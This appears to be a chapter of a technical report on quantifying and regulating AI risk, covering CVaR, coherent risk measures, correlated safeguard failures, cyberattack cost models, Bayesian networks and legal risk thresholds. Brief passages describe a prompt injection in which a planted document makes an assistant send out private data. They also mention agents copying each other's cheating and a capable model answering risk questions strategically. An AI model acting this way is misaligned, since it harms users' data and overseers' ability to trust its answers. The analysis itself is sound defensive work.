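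*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) shows how badly a robot could choose by minimizing value at risk (VaR). One option costs 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. The other costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion units with the same probabilities. With β at 30 percent, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the robot picks the second. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. The paper reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

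A regulator could adopt CVaR and keep δ by setting δ as the limit on the buffered probability of failure, which is the share β of worst cases whose average harm equals the threshold *t*. Suppose failure means more than 10 units of harm. System D's ordinary failure probability is one in a million, but the worst 0.1 percent of its uses cause 10 units on average, so its buffered probability is about one in 1,000. With δ at 10⁻⁴, System D passes a test of ordinary probability but fails a test of buffered probability, while System C passes both. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives the general rule that the buffered probability is at most δ exactly when CVaR_δ(*H*) is at most *t*.

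The choice of β, like the choice of δ, is a value judgement. If β is 1 percent, CVaR is 1 for both the small and the large loss. If β is 10⁻⁸, CVaR is 1 for the small loss and a million for the large one.

### How far tests can measure severity

Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that estimates of CVaR are less stable than estimates of VaR, because a few extreme results can dominate them. System D's true CVaR for the worst one in 10,000 uses is 101. Suppose testers estimate it from 100,000 runs. They have a 90 percent chance of seeing no severe failure, in which case their estimate will be at most 1. If they see one, it will be about 1,000.

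An upper bound also requires a cap on the harm. If no use can cause more than *M* units, and testers see no harm in *n* independent uses, the rule of three gives

expected harm ≤ *M* × 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence

Showing that expected harm per use is below 0.01 takes 3 million uses without a failure if the maximum harm per use, *M*, is 10,000, and 300 million if *M* is a million. Without a cap on harm, no amount of testing is enough, because a failure too rare to appear in the tests might cause any amount of harm. A bank can cap the harm from a shopping agent by refusing any payment above $500. No such cap exists for a model that might help someone build a weapon, so analysts have to rely on causal models of how that harm could occur.

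### Which axioms a regulator should want

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone restate these properties for robots. They imagine an agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do. The deposit, ρ(*H*), is the measure of risk.

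- **Monotonicity:** if *H* ≤ *H*′ whatever happens, then ρ(*H*) ≤ ρ(*H*′). A robot that never does more damage than another needs no larger deposit.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(*H* + *c*) = ρ(*H*) + *c*. A certain extra cost of $100 adds $100 to the deposit.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(*bH*) = *b* × ρ(*H*) for any *b* ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(*H* + *H*′) ≤ ρ(*H*) + ρ(*H*′). Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

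| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst possible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average plus variance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of harm above *t* | Yes | No | No | Only if *t* = 0 |

Majumdar and Pavone say that average plus variance, a common risk measure in robotics, also fails translation invariance. This is a mistake, because adding a fixed loss to every outcome raises the average by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

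Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to defend. It requires that a system never be rated safer than one whose costs are as low or lower in every circumstance. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, each equally likely, with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The second controller is never better, but its costs vary less, so adding the average and the variance gives it a lower risk score (3.44 against 3.75). Regulators should not accept a measure that rates the second controller as safer.

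Positive homogeneity is more doubtful. For money, as Majumdar and Pavone say, it amounts to a change of units. But an accident that injures 10,000 people may be more than ten times as bad as one that injures 1,000, because the hospitals can't treat everyone. A regulator who wants the measure to reflect this must give up subadditivity as well, since subadditivity requires that ρ(2*H*) ≤ 2ρ(*H*).

Subadditivity is useful because it lets a regulator certify systems separately and treat the sum of their risks as an upper bound on the total. Value at risk isn't subadditive. Suppose two independent systems each have a 0.9 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. With β at 1 percent, each has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1.8 percent, so their combined value at risk is 100. A threshold on deaths has the same defect. If one faulty update makes two systems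 kill 30 people each in a single incident, each system stays under a limit of 50, but the total of 60 exceeds it.

Finance researchers disagree about whether subadditivity is always desirable. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues show in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* that a subadditive risk measure can let a merged company hold so little capital that the risk of a shortfall rises. They propose an additional "regulator's condition", which value at risk meets at a suitable confidence level. Rau-Bredow argues in *Bigger is not Always Safer* that a merger between banks that lend to each other can create new risks of contagion.

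The inequality compares harms that stay the same when added together. The contagion objection doesn't refute it, but it does apply to cases where harms change in combination, and there the inequality is irrelevant. If two hospitals replace their separate advice lines with one shared model, or if agents copy each other's cheating as Vaid's did, the combined harm is no longer *H* + *H*′, so the regulator needs a test of the combined system.

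### Who bears the harm

Any single number also hides how harm is distributed among people. The advice line in the earlier example caused six deaths a year among 2,000 heart-attack callers. If everyone faces the same risk, each caller has a 0.3 percent chance of dying because of a failure. If all six deaths occur among 100 callers who speak little English, the risk to each of them is 6 percent. Expected harm, the exceedance curve and CVaR for a random call are the same in both cases.

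One of Majumdar and Pavone's additional axioms is that systems with the same distribution of costs have the same risk, so they would require a measure to give the same result for both systems. They also assume that every cost can be expressed in money. These assumptions suit a deposit for repairs better than they suit a public regulator, which may have to weigh a death against a privacy breach and may owe each group of callers some protection.

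A regulator could instead set separate limits on expected harm, on the worst cases and on the risk to each group. This doesn't lower the confidence level. If every test has 95 percent confidence, a system that breaks any limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that limit's test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. But good systems will fail more often, and each group needs its own sample, which at a δ of 1 percent means 299 clean calls per group.

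### Adding up failure modes

The probability that at least one of several failures occurs is never higher than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. A regulator can therefore divide an overall limit among the failures, and if each stays within its share, the probability of any failure occurring stays within the limit.

The budget that Levy and Perl set for their braking system is a sum of this kind, but it has no term for severity. If condition *i* affects a share *ωᵢ* of driving time, and a failure under it has probability *pᵢ* and causes *sᵢ* units of harm on average, the budget becomes

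expected harm = Σ *ωᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

In the earlier example, glare accounted for 30 percent of the permitted failures, scratches for 20 percent and sensor noise for 50 percent. Suppose a failure in glare does ten times as much harm as any other failure, perhaps because it tends to happen on faster roads. Glare then accounts for 81 percent of the expected harm. An engineer who wants to reduce harm should therefore start with glare, although noise causes more failures.

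The budget can also miss combinations of conditions. If glare affects 10 percent of driving time and scratches 1 percent, and the two are independent, both are present 0.1 percent of the time. Glare on a scratched lens may scatter light and be much worse than either problem alone. If the failure probability with both present is 10⁻⁵, the combination contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the total limit of 10⁻⁹. Testers who simulate glare and scratches separately would miss this, so the combination needs its own line in the budget.

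### Safeguards that fail together

The total probability of failure is roughly the sum of the probabilities of each failure mode, while the probability that independent safeguards all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Suppose two automated checkers each miss one dangerous answer in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given dangerous answer is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

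Now suppose that 10 percent of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as slang that neither understands. If *m* is each checker's miss probability and *c* the shared fraction, then

probability that both miss ≈ *c* × *m* + [(1 − *c*) × *m*]²

This gives 10⁻⁴ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the independent figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the shared cause, so a third checker with the same blind spot would hardly help. Even a shared fraction of 0.1 percent would double the independent figure.

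Without any evidence about dependence, the only guaranteed upper bound on the joint probability is 10⁻³, because one checker might miss everything the other misses. Testers can lower this bound by collecting answers that the first checker missed and running the second one on them. If it catches all of 299 such answers, it misses at most 1 percent of them at 95 percent confidence, and the joint probability is at most 10⁻⁵ if the first checker's miss rate is accurate. The 299 answers must be typical of the first checker's misses, and a collection of well-known attacks would probably be too easy.

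### Three layers built on one model

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single safeguard can make an AI agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit residents in three rooms. Before the robot sets off, a user layer checks its plan against its instructions and policies. An operational layer checks the surroundings, and might detect that one room is closed for a medical procedure. A functional layer controls the robot as it moves, for instance by limiting the force of its arm.

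The robot is safe only if all three layers work. Bensalem and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the layers succeed in 95, 90 and 92 percent of runs. If nothing is known about how their failures overlap, the robot is safe in at least 77 percent of runs (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2). If the failures are independent, it is safe in 78.7 percent. If each pair of layers fails together in 2 percent of runs and all three fail together in 0.4 percent, the figure is 82.6 percent.

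One formula that Bensalem and colleagues present as a lower bound on safety is actually an upper bound, so a regulator can't certify a system with it. The formula adds the three pairwise overlaps to 77 percent and gives 83 percent, which is higher than the exact figure of 82.6 percent. The difference of 0.4 points is the share of runs in which all three layers fail, which the formula counts as safe.

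The layers may well fail together if they all rely on the same language model, since one malicious prompt could mislead every check. Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence is then too pessimistic. That is true of their robot, where each layer guards against a different danger and any failure makes the run unsafe. When several failures occur in the same run, more of the other runs have no failures. But when two checkers guard against the same danger, assuming independence is far too optimistic, as the calculation above shows.

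Severity matters even in the robot's case. If the three layers failed independently, they would all fail together in 0.04 percent of runs, a tenth of the rate assumed for layers that share a model. Sharing a model could therefore reduce the number of unsafe runs but make the worst kind, in which no layer works, ten times as common. Under a limit on failure probability, the shared model would count only as an improvement.

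Bensalem and colleagues suggest two ways to make the layers less dependent on each other. The functional layer can use a separate mathematical model of the robot's movement, or different layers can use different language models. They expect the second approach to leave some correlation, because leading models learn from much of the same text and every layer processes the same plan. They don't measure how much either approach reduces joint failures. Until someone does, a regulator should credit a company's second safeguard only with the failures that tests show it catches after the first misses them.

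## Catastrophic and deliberate harms without a failure record

Testers can measure how often a second safeguard catches what the first one missed because they can generate as many dangerous answers as they need, but they can't generate catastrophes to measure how often those happen. Suppose no AI-assisted attack has killed more than 50 people in the past four years. If each year were an independent trial, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 53 percent on the annual probability of such an attack, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one.

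The years aren't alike either, since models, users and safeguards keep changing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, but by this arithmetic a few years without an attack give only a very loose bound.

### Attackers who respond to the defences

Suppose a model's safeguards block 99 percent of attacks by one route and 90 percent by another, and 95 percent of attacks use the better-defended route. About 1.5 percent of attacks then succeed. Once attackers learn that the second route works better, they all switch to it and 10 percent of attacks succeed, although the model is the same. Improving the stronger safeguard to 99.9 percent would have lowered the measured success rate to 0.6 percent, but attackers who switched would still succeed 10 percent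 of the time.

A regulator should therefore look at the attack success rate on the weakest known route rather than the average. Even that rate is not a guaranteed upper bound, because attackers may find a route that no tester knows about.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the term threat modelling for risk modelling that includes an adversary who intends harm. Part of such a risk model can still be measured as a frequency. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers give novices an AI model and a fixed task, and count how many more succeed than without it. But researchers can't randomly sample the people who will one day want to attack a power grid, so any estimate of the number of attempts remains a degree of belief.

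### Checking a degree of belief

In the earlier example of a court hearing on whether to suspend a model, one expert put the chance of an attack in the coming month at 1 in 500 and the other at 1 in 50,000. A month without an attack would only slightly favour the lower estimate. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 126 years without an attack to favour that estimate by 20 to 1. A single attack would favour the higher estimate by 100 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for the judge's decision.

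She can check the experts' records on other questions. An expert who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated events should see about one of them happen. If five happen, the expert's estimates were probably too low, because if they were right, five or more events would happen only about 0.3 percent of the time. A good record on ordinary events may not carry over to unprecedented ones. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants noted that skilled generalist forecasters can sometimes compete with specialists, but some doubted that this would hold for technical questions about AI.

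Another way is to break the estimate into steps and test the ones that can be tested. The methods below all do this in some form.

### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

Engineers can estimate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains that this doesn't work for a neural network, because it has no comparable parts with known failure rates and further training can change how it makes decisions. Test results don't replace those failure rates, because they give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, a more skilled or patient user may still succeed.

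The method starts by listing four aspects of the system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level, with the others fixed, to find which new harms become possible. They then look for harms the system could cause by doing something well, by doing something badly, or through a combination of two aspects that are harmless separately.

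For each serious hazard, the assessors trace a pathway between the system and the harm. They work both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, since each direction can reveal steps the other misses. In one example, an assistant can add outside documents to its reference library, and an attacker plants one with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine question and sends private data to the attacker.

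Finally, they assign the severity and likelihood of each pathway to broad bands, which can each span a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood calculation as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands represent uncertainty better than single figures, but the uncertainty grows quickly when factors are multiplied. If assessors can only place each of the three factors within a tenfold range, the product has a thousandfold range. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of precision to cover more hazards, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

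### An attack chain with ranges

In a hypothetical type of cyberattack, the attacker has to get into a company's network, reach its important systems and then damage them. An analyst gives a 90 percent range for each quantity and estimates the probability of each later step assuming that the earlier steps worked.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 20 | 100 | 500 |
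| Probability of getting in | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Probability of reaching important systems | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Probability of doing damage | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.2 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Multiplying the middle values gives an expected loss of $2.4 million a year. Multiplying the low values gives $8,000, and multiplying the high values gives $720 million. Those extremes are unlikely if the errors in the five estimates are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If each range is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the loss is about $160,000 to $36 million.

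But the errors probably aren't independent. If the analyst has underestimated how good AI is at writing attack code, she has probably underestimated the numbers in several rows. If all five errors always moved together, the 90 percent range would be the full $8,000 to $720 million. The assumption of independence, which doesn't appear in the table, therefore lowers the top of the range by a factor of 20.

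Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which participants in the 2026 workshop identified as a general weakness. Jackson and colleagues call the assumption "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Estimating the correlations is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. The estimates may also be so uncertain that including them does not improve the risk model.

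### From benchmark scores to dollars

The most detailed attempt so far to put figures on such chains is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine types of cyberattack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. Without significant help from AI, its estimate is

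10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI changes each factor. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (which uses real software vulnerabilities). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked nine cybersecurity experts questions of the form "If an AI can solve this task, how likely is an attacker using it to get into the network?"

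For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This procedure, a form of structured expert elicitation, is meant to reduce overconfidence and bring out information that only one expert has.

A computer then fitted a curve to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the curve's average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. A curve that runs from 50 to 800 attacks a year, with 200 most likely, has an average of 275. The computer drew random values from the curves, multiplied them and repeated this many times. It took all the values in each round from the same expert, so one person's optimism or pessimism carried through the whole chain.

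One ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware model, with the following results.

| Estimate | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attack, with the best AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
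| Annual loss, with the best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Annual loss, with AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The range for 2025 spans a factor of about 200 and overlaps heavily with the range for more capable AI. These ranges may be too narrow. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attacks were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

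Some results also seem to be artefacts. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed high values and lowered the average. The link from benchmarks to harm is also weak in places. The model ties ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, although Murray and colleagues say that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

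The baseline was tested against outside data. It implies that each criminal group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If every group collected that much, the total would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. A baseline ten times higher would have looked implausible. This check isn't possible for an attack that has never happened, because there is no total to compare with.

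The models leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They also rely on experts' estimates of average losses, which are hard to judge when rare disasters account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider the results more useful for comparing risks.

### Networks that update

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences and a probability for every combination of values. Murray and colleagues use small networks to represent individual attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks that also include defences and other influences, and that estimate the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold.

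Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is strong at cyberattacks. An attack has five steps, each of which succeeds 60 percent of the time with a strong model and 10 percent with a weak one. The average for each step is 25 percent, and multiplying five independent steps gives a success rate of about 0.1 percent. But the same model helps with every step, so the correct calculation is

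0.3 × 0.6⁵ + 0.7 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 2.3 percent

That is 24 times the figure calculated by treating the steps as independent. A network with one node for the model's strength and arrows from it to all five steps accounts for this dependence automatically.

Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If the model passes a test that 90 percent of strong models and 20 percent of weak ones pass, the probability that it is strong rises from 30 to 66 percent, and the attack's estimated success rate rises to 5.1 percent. If a regulator had set a limit of 3 percent, this one result would have moved the estimate above it. Analysts can change one input at a time to find out which capability or defence matters most.

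Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small imaginary dataset. An estimate of 20 percent with a weight of ten trials counts as two successes in ten. If a real study then finds 12 successes in 30 trials, the combined estimate is 14 in 40, or 35 percent. The more weight the expert's opinion gets, the more real data it takes to move the combined estimate away from it.

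Such networks have helped analysts with other rare accidents, such as ship collisions and chains of failures in chemical plants. But a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate the threats that their publishers sell protection against.

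Since nobody has a dataset of intolerable AI risks, one proposal is to test a network indirectly. Analysts can check whether it covers the known kinds of attack, whether its results agree with those of red teams (testers who play the attacker), and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. A network that fails these tests is probably wrong, but one that passes could still be badly wrong about a new kind of attack.

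### What the workshop left open

Participants in the 2026 workshop worried that models covering only a few scenarios give something like a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound is useful for deciding which defence to improve first, but a regulator needs an upper bound to judge whether a system is safe enough. There is no agreed test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough to provide one.

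When data are poor, a more detailed model can give a "false sense of accuracy" while its results depend heavily on guesses. Participants favoured building several imperfect models with different assumptions. If two models' estimates of annual damage differ by a factor of ten but both rank the same defence first, a regulator can still act on the ranking. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share data or experts.

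Jackson and colleagues call the use of AI systems as simulated experts circular, since the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable system might also recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Participants wanted more research on the method because human experts are scarce and expensive, but the method first needs to be checked against known outcomes.

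They also disagreed about how often to update a model, though most thought that developments such as a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack should trigger a review. To make this practical, they proposed recording each assumption and its evidence, so that analysts can quickly find the assumptions that a new development has overturned.

### Bounding harm from a learner's own beliefs

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues examined whether a machine could calculate such bounds. Their guardrail is a program that gives starting weights to many theories about how the world works and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Before an AI agent acts, the guardrail calculates how likely the action is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high.

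Averaging over all the theories could be dangerous, because the true theory may be one that the program considers unlikely. Bengio and colleagues instead search for the most alarming theory that is still plausible. This works because evidence rarely misleads a Bayesian learner very badly. With probability at least 1 − α, the weight of the true theory never falls below α times its starting weight. If that starting weight was at least *w*, then at the same confidence

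true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among theories with a weight of at least α × *w*

Suppose one theory has a weight of 90 percent and puts the chance of harm from an action at one in a million. A second has a weight of 9.9 percent and puts it at one in 10,000, and a third has a weight of 0.1 percent and puts it at 20 percent. The weighted average is about one in 5,000. With α at 5 percent and *w* at 1 percent, the guardrail includes every theory with a weight of at least 0.05 percent, so the bound is 20 percent. If *w* is 10 percent, the cut-off rises to 0.5 percent, the third theory is excluded and the bound falls to one in 10,000.

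The bound therefore depends heavily on *w*, which can't be determined from data. It also requires the true theory to be among those the program includes, and harm to be precisely defined. Calculating the exact weights is impractical for a realistic range of theories, so a real guardrail would need approximations, whose errors the bound doesn't cover. The bound applies to one action at a time, so the risk adds up when an agent takes many.

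Under those assumptions, the result, unlike ordinary sampling bounds, covers data that aren't independent. This suits an agent whose actions change what it observes next. But it is a mathematical result about idealised learners, and a regulator couldn't yet use it to certify a product.

### What a claim of "low" risk rests on

AI companies still describe their most serious risks mostly in words. Jackson and colleagues found that the companies' thresholds for cyber risk generally include no explicit probabilities and often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant".

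The word "low" is just as vague. A developer that calls the risk of a catastrophe low could mean that its model can't cause one, that the model wouldn't try to, or that safeguards would probably stop it.

Describing a risk as low doesn't explain why it is low, and the reason matters. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, there is a 30 percent chance that it would try, and if it tries, a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these probabilities gives a total risk of 0.15 percent. If a later model is 80 percent likely to be capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 12 percent. A risk that is low because of limited capability can therefore rise quickly with the next model, while one that is low because of strong safeguards might not.

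Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's first scaling policy, which sorted models into safety levels. She treats the levels as a measurement of something nobody can observe directly. They would have to be valid, meaning that a higher level indicates more risk, and reliable, meaning that different assessors would assign a model the same level.

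### False precision

Critics argue that putting numbers on such judgements makes them look like measurements. Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe with specific quantities, such as thousands of deaths, without rigorously justifying them. A probability of "0.15 percent" is open to the same objection, since another expert might have said 5 percent. Once the figure is in a summary, readers may forget where it came from, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study.

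The usual reply is that a decision to release a model already implies a probability. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple comparison of expected benefit and cost, the release is worthwhile only if

probability of catastrophe < benefit / cost = $10 billion / $1 trillion = 1 percent

A company that releases the model is acting as if the probability were below 1 percent, even if it hasn't written a number down. Stating the number lets others challenge it.

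This reply is sound but incomplete, because it gives a limit without showing that anyone has good grounds for believing the risk is below it. It also assumes that the company pays for all the damage. If the company would receive all the benefits but pay for only 1 percent of the damage, its break-even probability is 100 percent, so its decision to release the model is no evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

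Reporting a range of estimates answers much of the objection. Jackson and colleagues recommend probability distributions partly to guard against the overconfidence of single figures. If credible estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, all of them are below the 1 percent limit, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they run from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the analysis hasn't settled whether the risk is below the limit, and a regulator who receives only the geometric midpoint of about 0.3 percent would wrongly conclude that it has.

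## Setting the acceptable level and giving it legal effect

Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, a regulator must still decide how much of it to accept. Suppose one failure in ten on the advice line's 2,000 heart-attack calls a year leads to a death. Setting δ at 1 percent would then allow two deaths a year, and setting it at 0.1 percent would allow one every five years. Testing can show which limit the line meets, but whether two deaths a year are acceptable depends on how much good the line does, what a safer one would cost and who bears the risk.

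*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how regulators in other industries have set an acceptable level of risk. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving, and a few compare costs and benefits systematically. Most seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country.

### Fixed limits

Many regulators allow a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for any individual. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a factor of 100,000.

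The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public per year of a plant's operation. A risk above 10⁻⁴ is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

If the health regulator adopted this band, the result would depend on whom it counted as exposed. With δ at 1 percent, a person who calls with a heart attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of a failure, which is ten times the unacceptable level. But if the line serves 4 million people, two deaths a year are a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per resident, which is broadly acceptable. A regulator that copies a limit must also copy its exposure unit. It should also check that the benefits are similar, since a caller may have no other source of advice at night, while people living near a reactor can get electricity elsewhere.

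### Comparison with a competent human

The regulator could instead require the line to do at least as well as the nurses it replaces. This takes some of the benefit into account, because a system that fails less often than the alternative saves lives even if its failure rate is high. But the regulator still has to decide which nurses to compare it with. Suppose nurses fail on 1 percent of heart-attack calls when rested and on 20 percent at the end of a double shift, and that 5 percent of these calls are taken at the end of a double shift. Their average failure rate is 1.95 percent, almost twice that of a rested nurse.

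Someone also has to measure the human rate. If nurses failed on 20 of 1,000 recorded calls, the lower bound on their true failure rate would be 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The line would need an upper bound on its own failure rate below that figure, which takes 229 calls without a failure, compared with 149 for a fixed limit of 2 percent. Since either bound could be wrong, confidence in the comparison is only 90 percent.

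Some AI failures have no human equivalent. A faulty update can cause an AI system to give the same bad advice to thousands of callers in one morning, more than one tired nurse could ever speak to in that time.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law excuses a company from taking a precaution only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose the regulator values preventing a death at $5 million. A nurse's review of the calls would cost $2 million a year and prevent one of the two deaths, so the hospital group must introduce it. A second review would cost $8 million and prevent the other death. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate. If the second review cost $100 million, the group could refuse to introduce it.

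No fixed multiple marks the boundary, and Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the rule is vague, makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for a reasonableness test of this kind while the EU's AI Act was still in draft. They took it from negligence law, in which courts weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and how much the precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. The last factor weighs against a speed limit of 5 km/h, which would prevent many road deaths but make cars of little use. It also weighs against having an advice line send every caller to hospital, which would never miss a heart attack but wouldn't help callers decide whether they needed to go.

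Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected that developers subject to the Commission's draft duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" would stop at the "state of the art", which in practice could mean whatever large technology companies do. They pointed out that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts so that OpenAI wouldn't outcompete it.

They acknowledged a strong objection to their own proposal. Weighing costs against safety is hard even for judges, and a company has a financial interest in resolving every doubt in favour of the cheaper option. They proposed resolving doubts in favour of precaution, as the gross-disproportion rule does, and involving regulators and the people affected. This only partly answers the objection, because the company still supplies most of the estimates of cost and benefit. A fixed ceiling would limit how much harm the company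 could justify with those estimates.

### Who may decide

The European Commission has called judging an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote this description and doubt that technical standards bodies can take on the responsibility. Industry insiders dominate these bodies, which have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money, formal eligibility or status to influence them. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits, and they note that companies already make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

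An accountable public authority should therefore choose δ and publish what it implies, such as "up to two deaths a year". Engineers and statisticians can then turn δ into a test. The authority also needs to hear from the people who bear the risk, because a majority may accept a danger that falls on someone else. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

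### Europe's number for driverless vehicles

The EU has already suggested a numerical limit for one kind of AI, in a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

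Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The manufacturer must take account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art, where available. According to the footnote, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

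The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers is almost three times the EU figure, at about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle meets the EU figure would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. The EU's small-series scheme allows only 1,500 registrations of each driverless type a year. If the first 1,500 vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year, they would need almost seven years to reach that total. Manufacturers can therefore design to the figure before approval, but they cannot show by testing that a vehicle meets it.

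### How much manufacturers can choose

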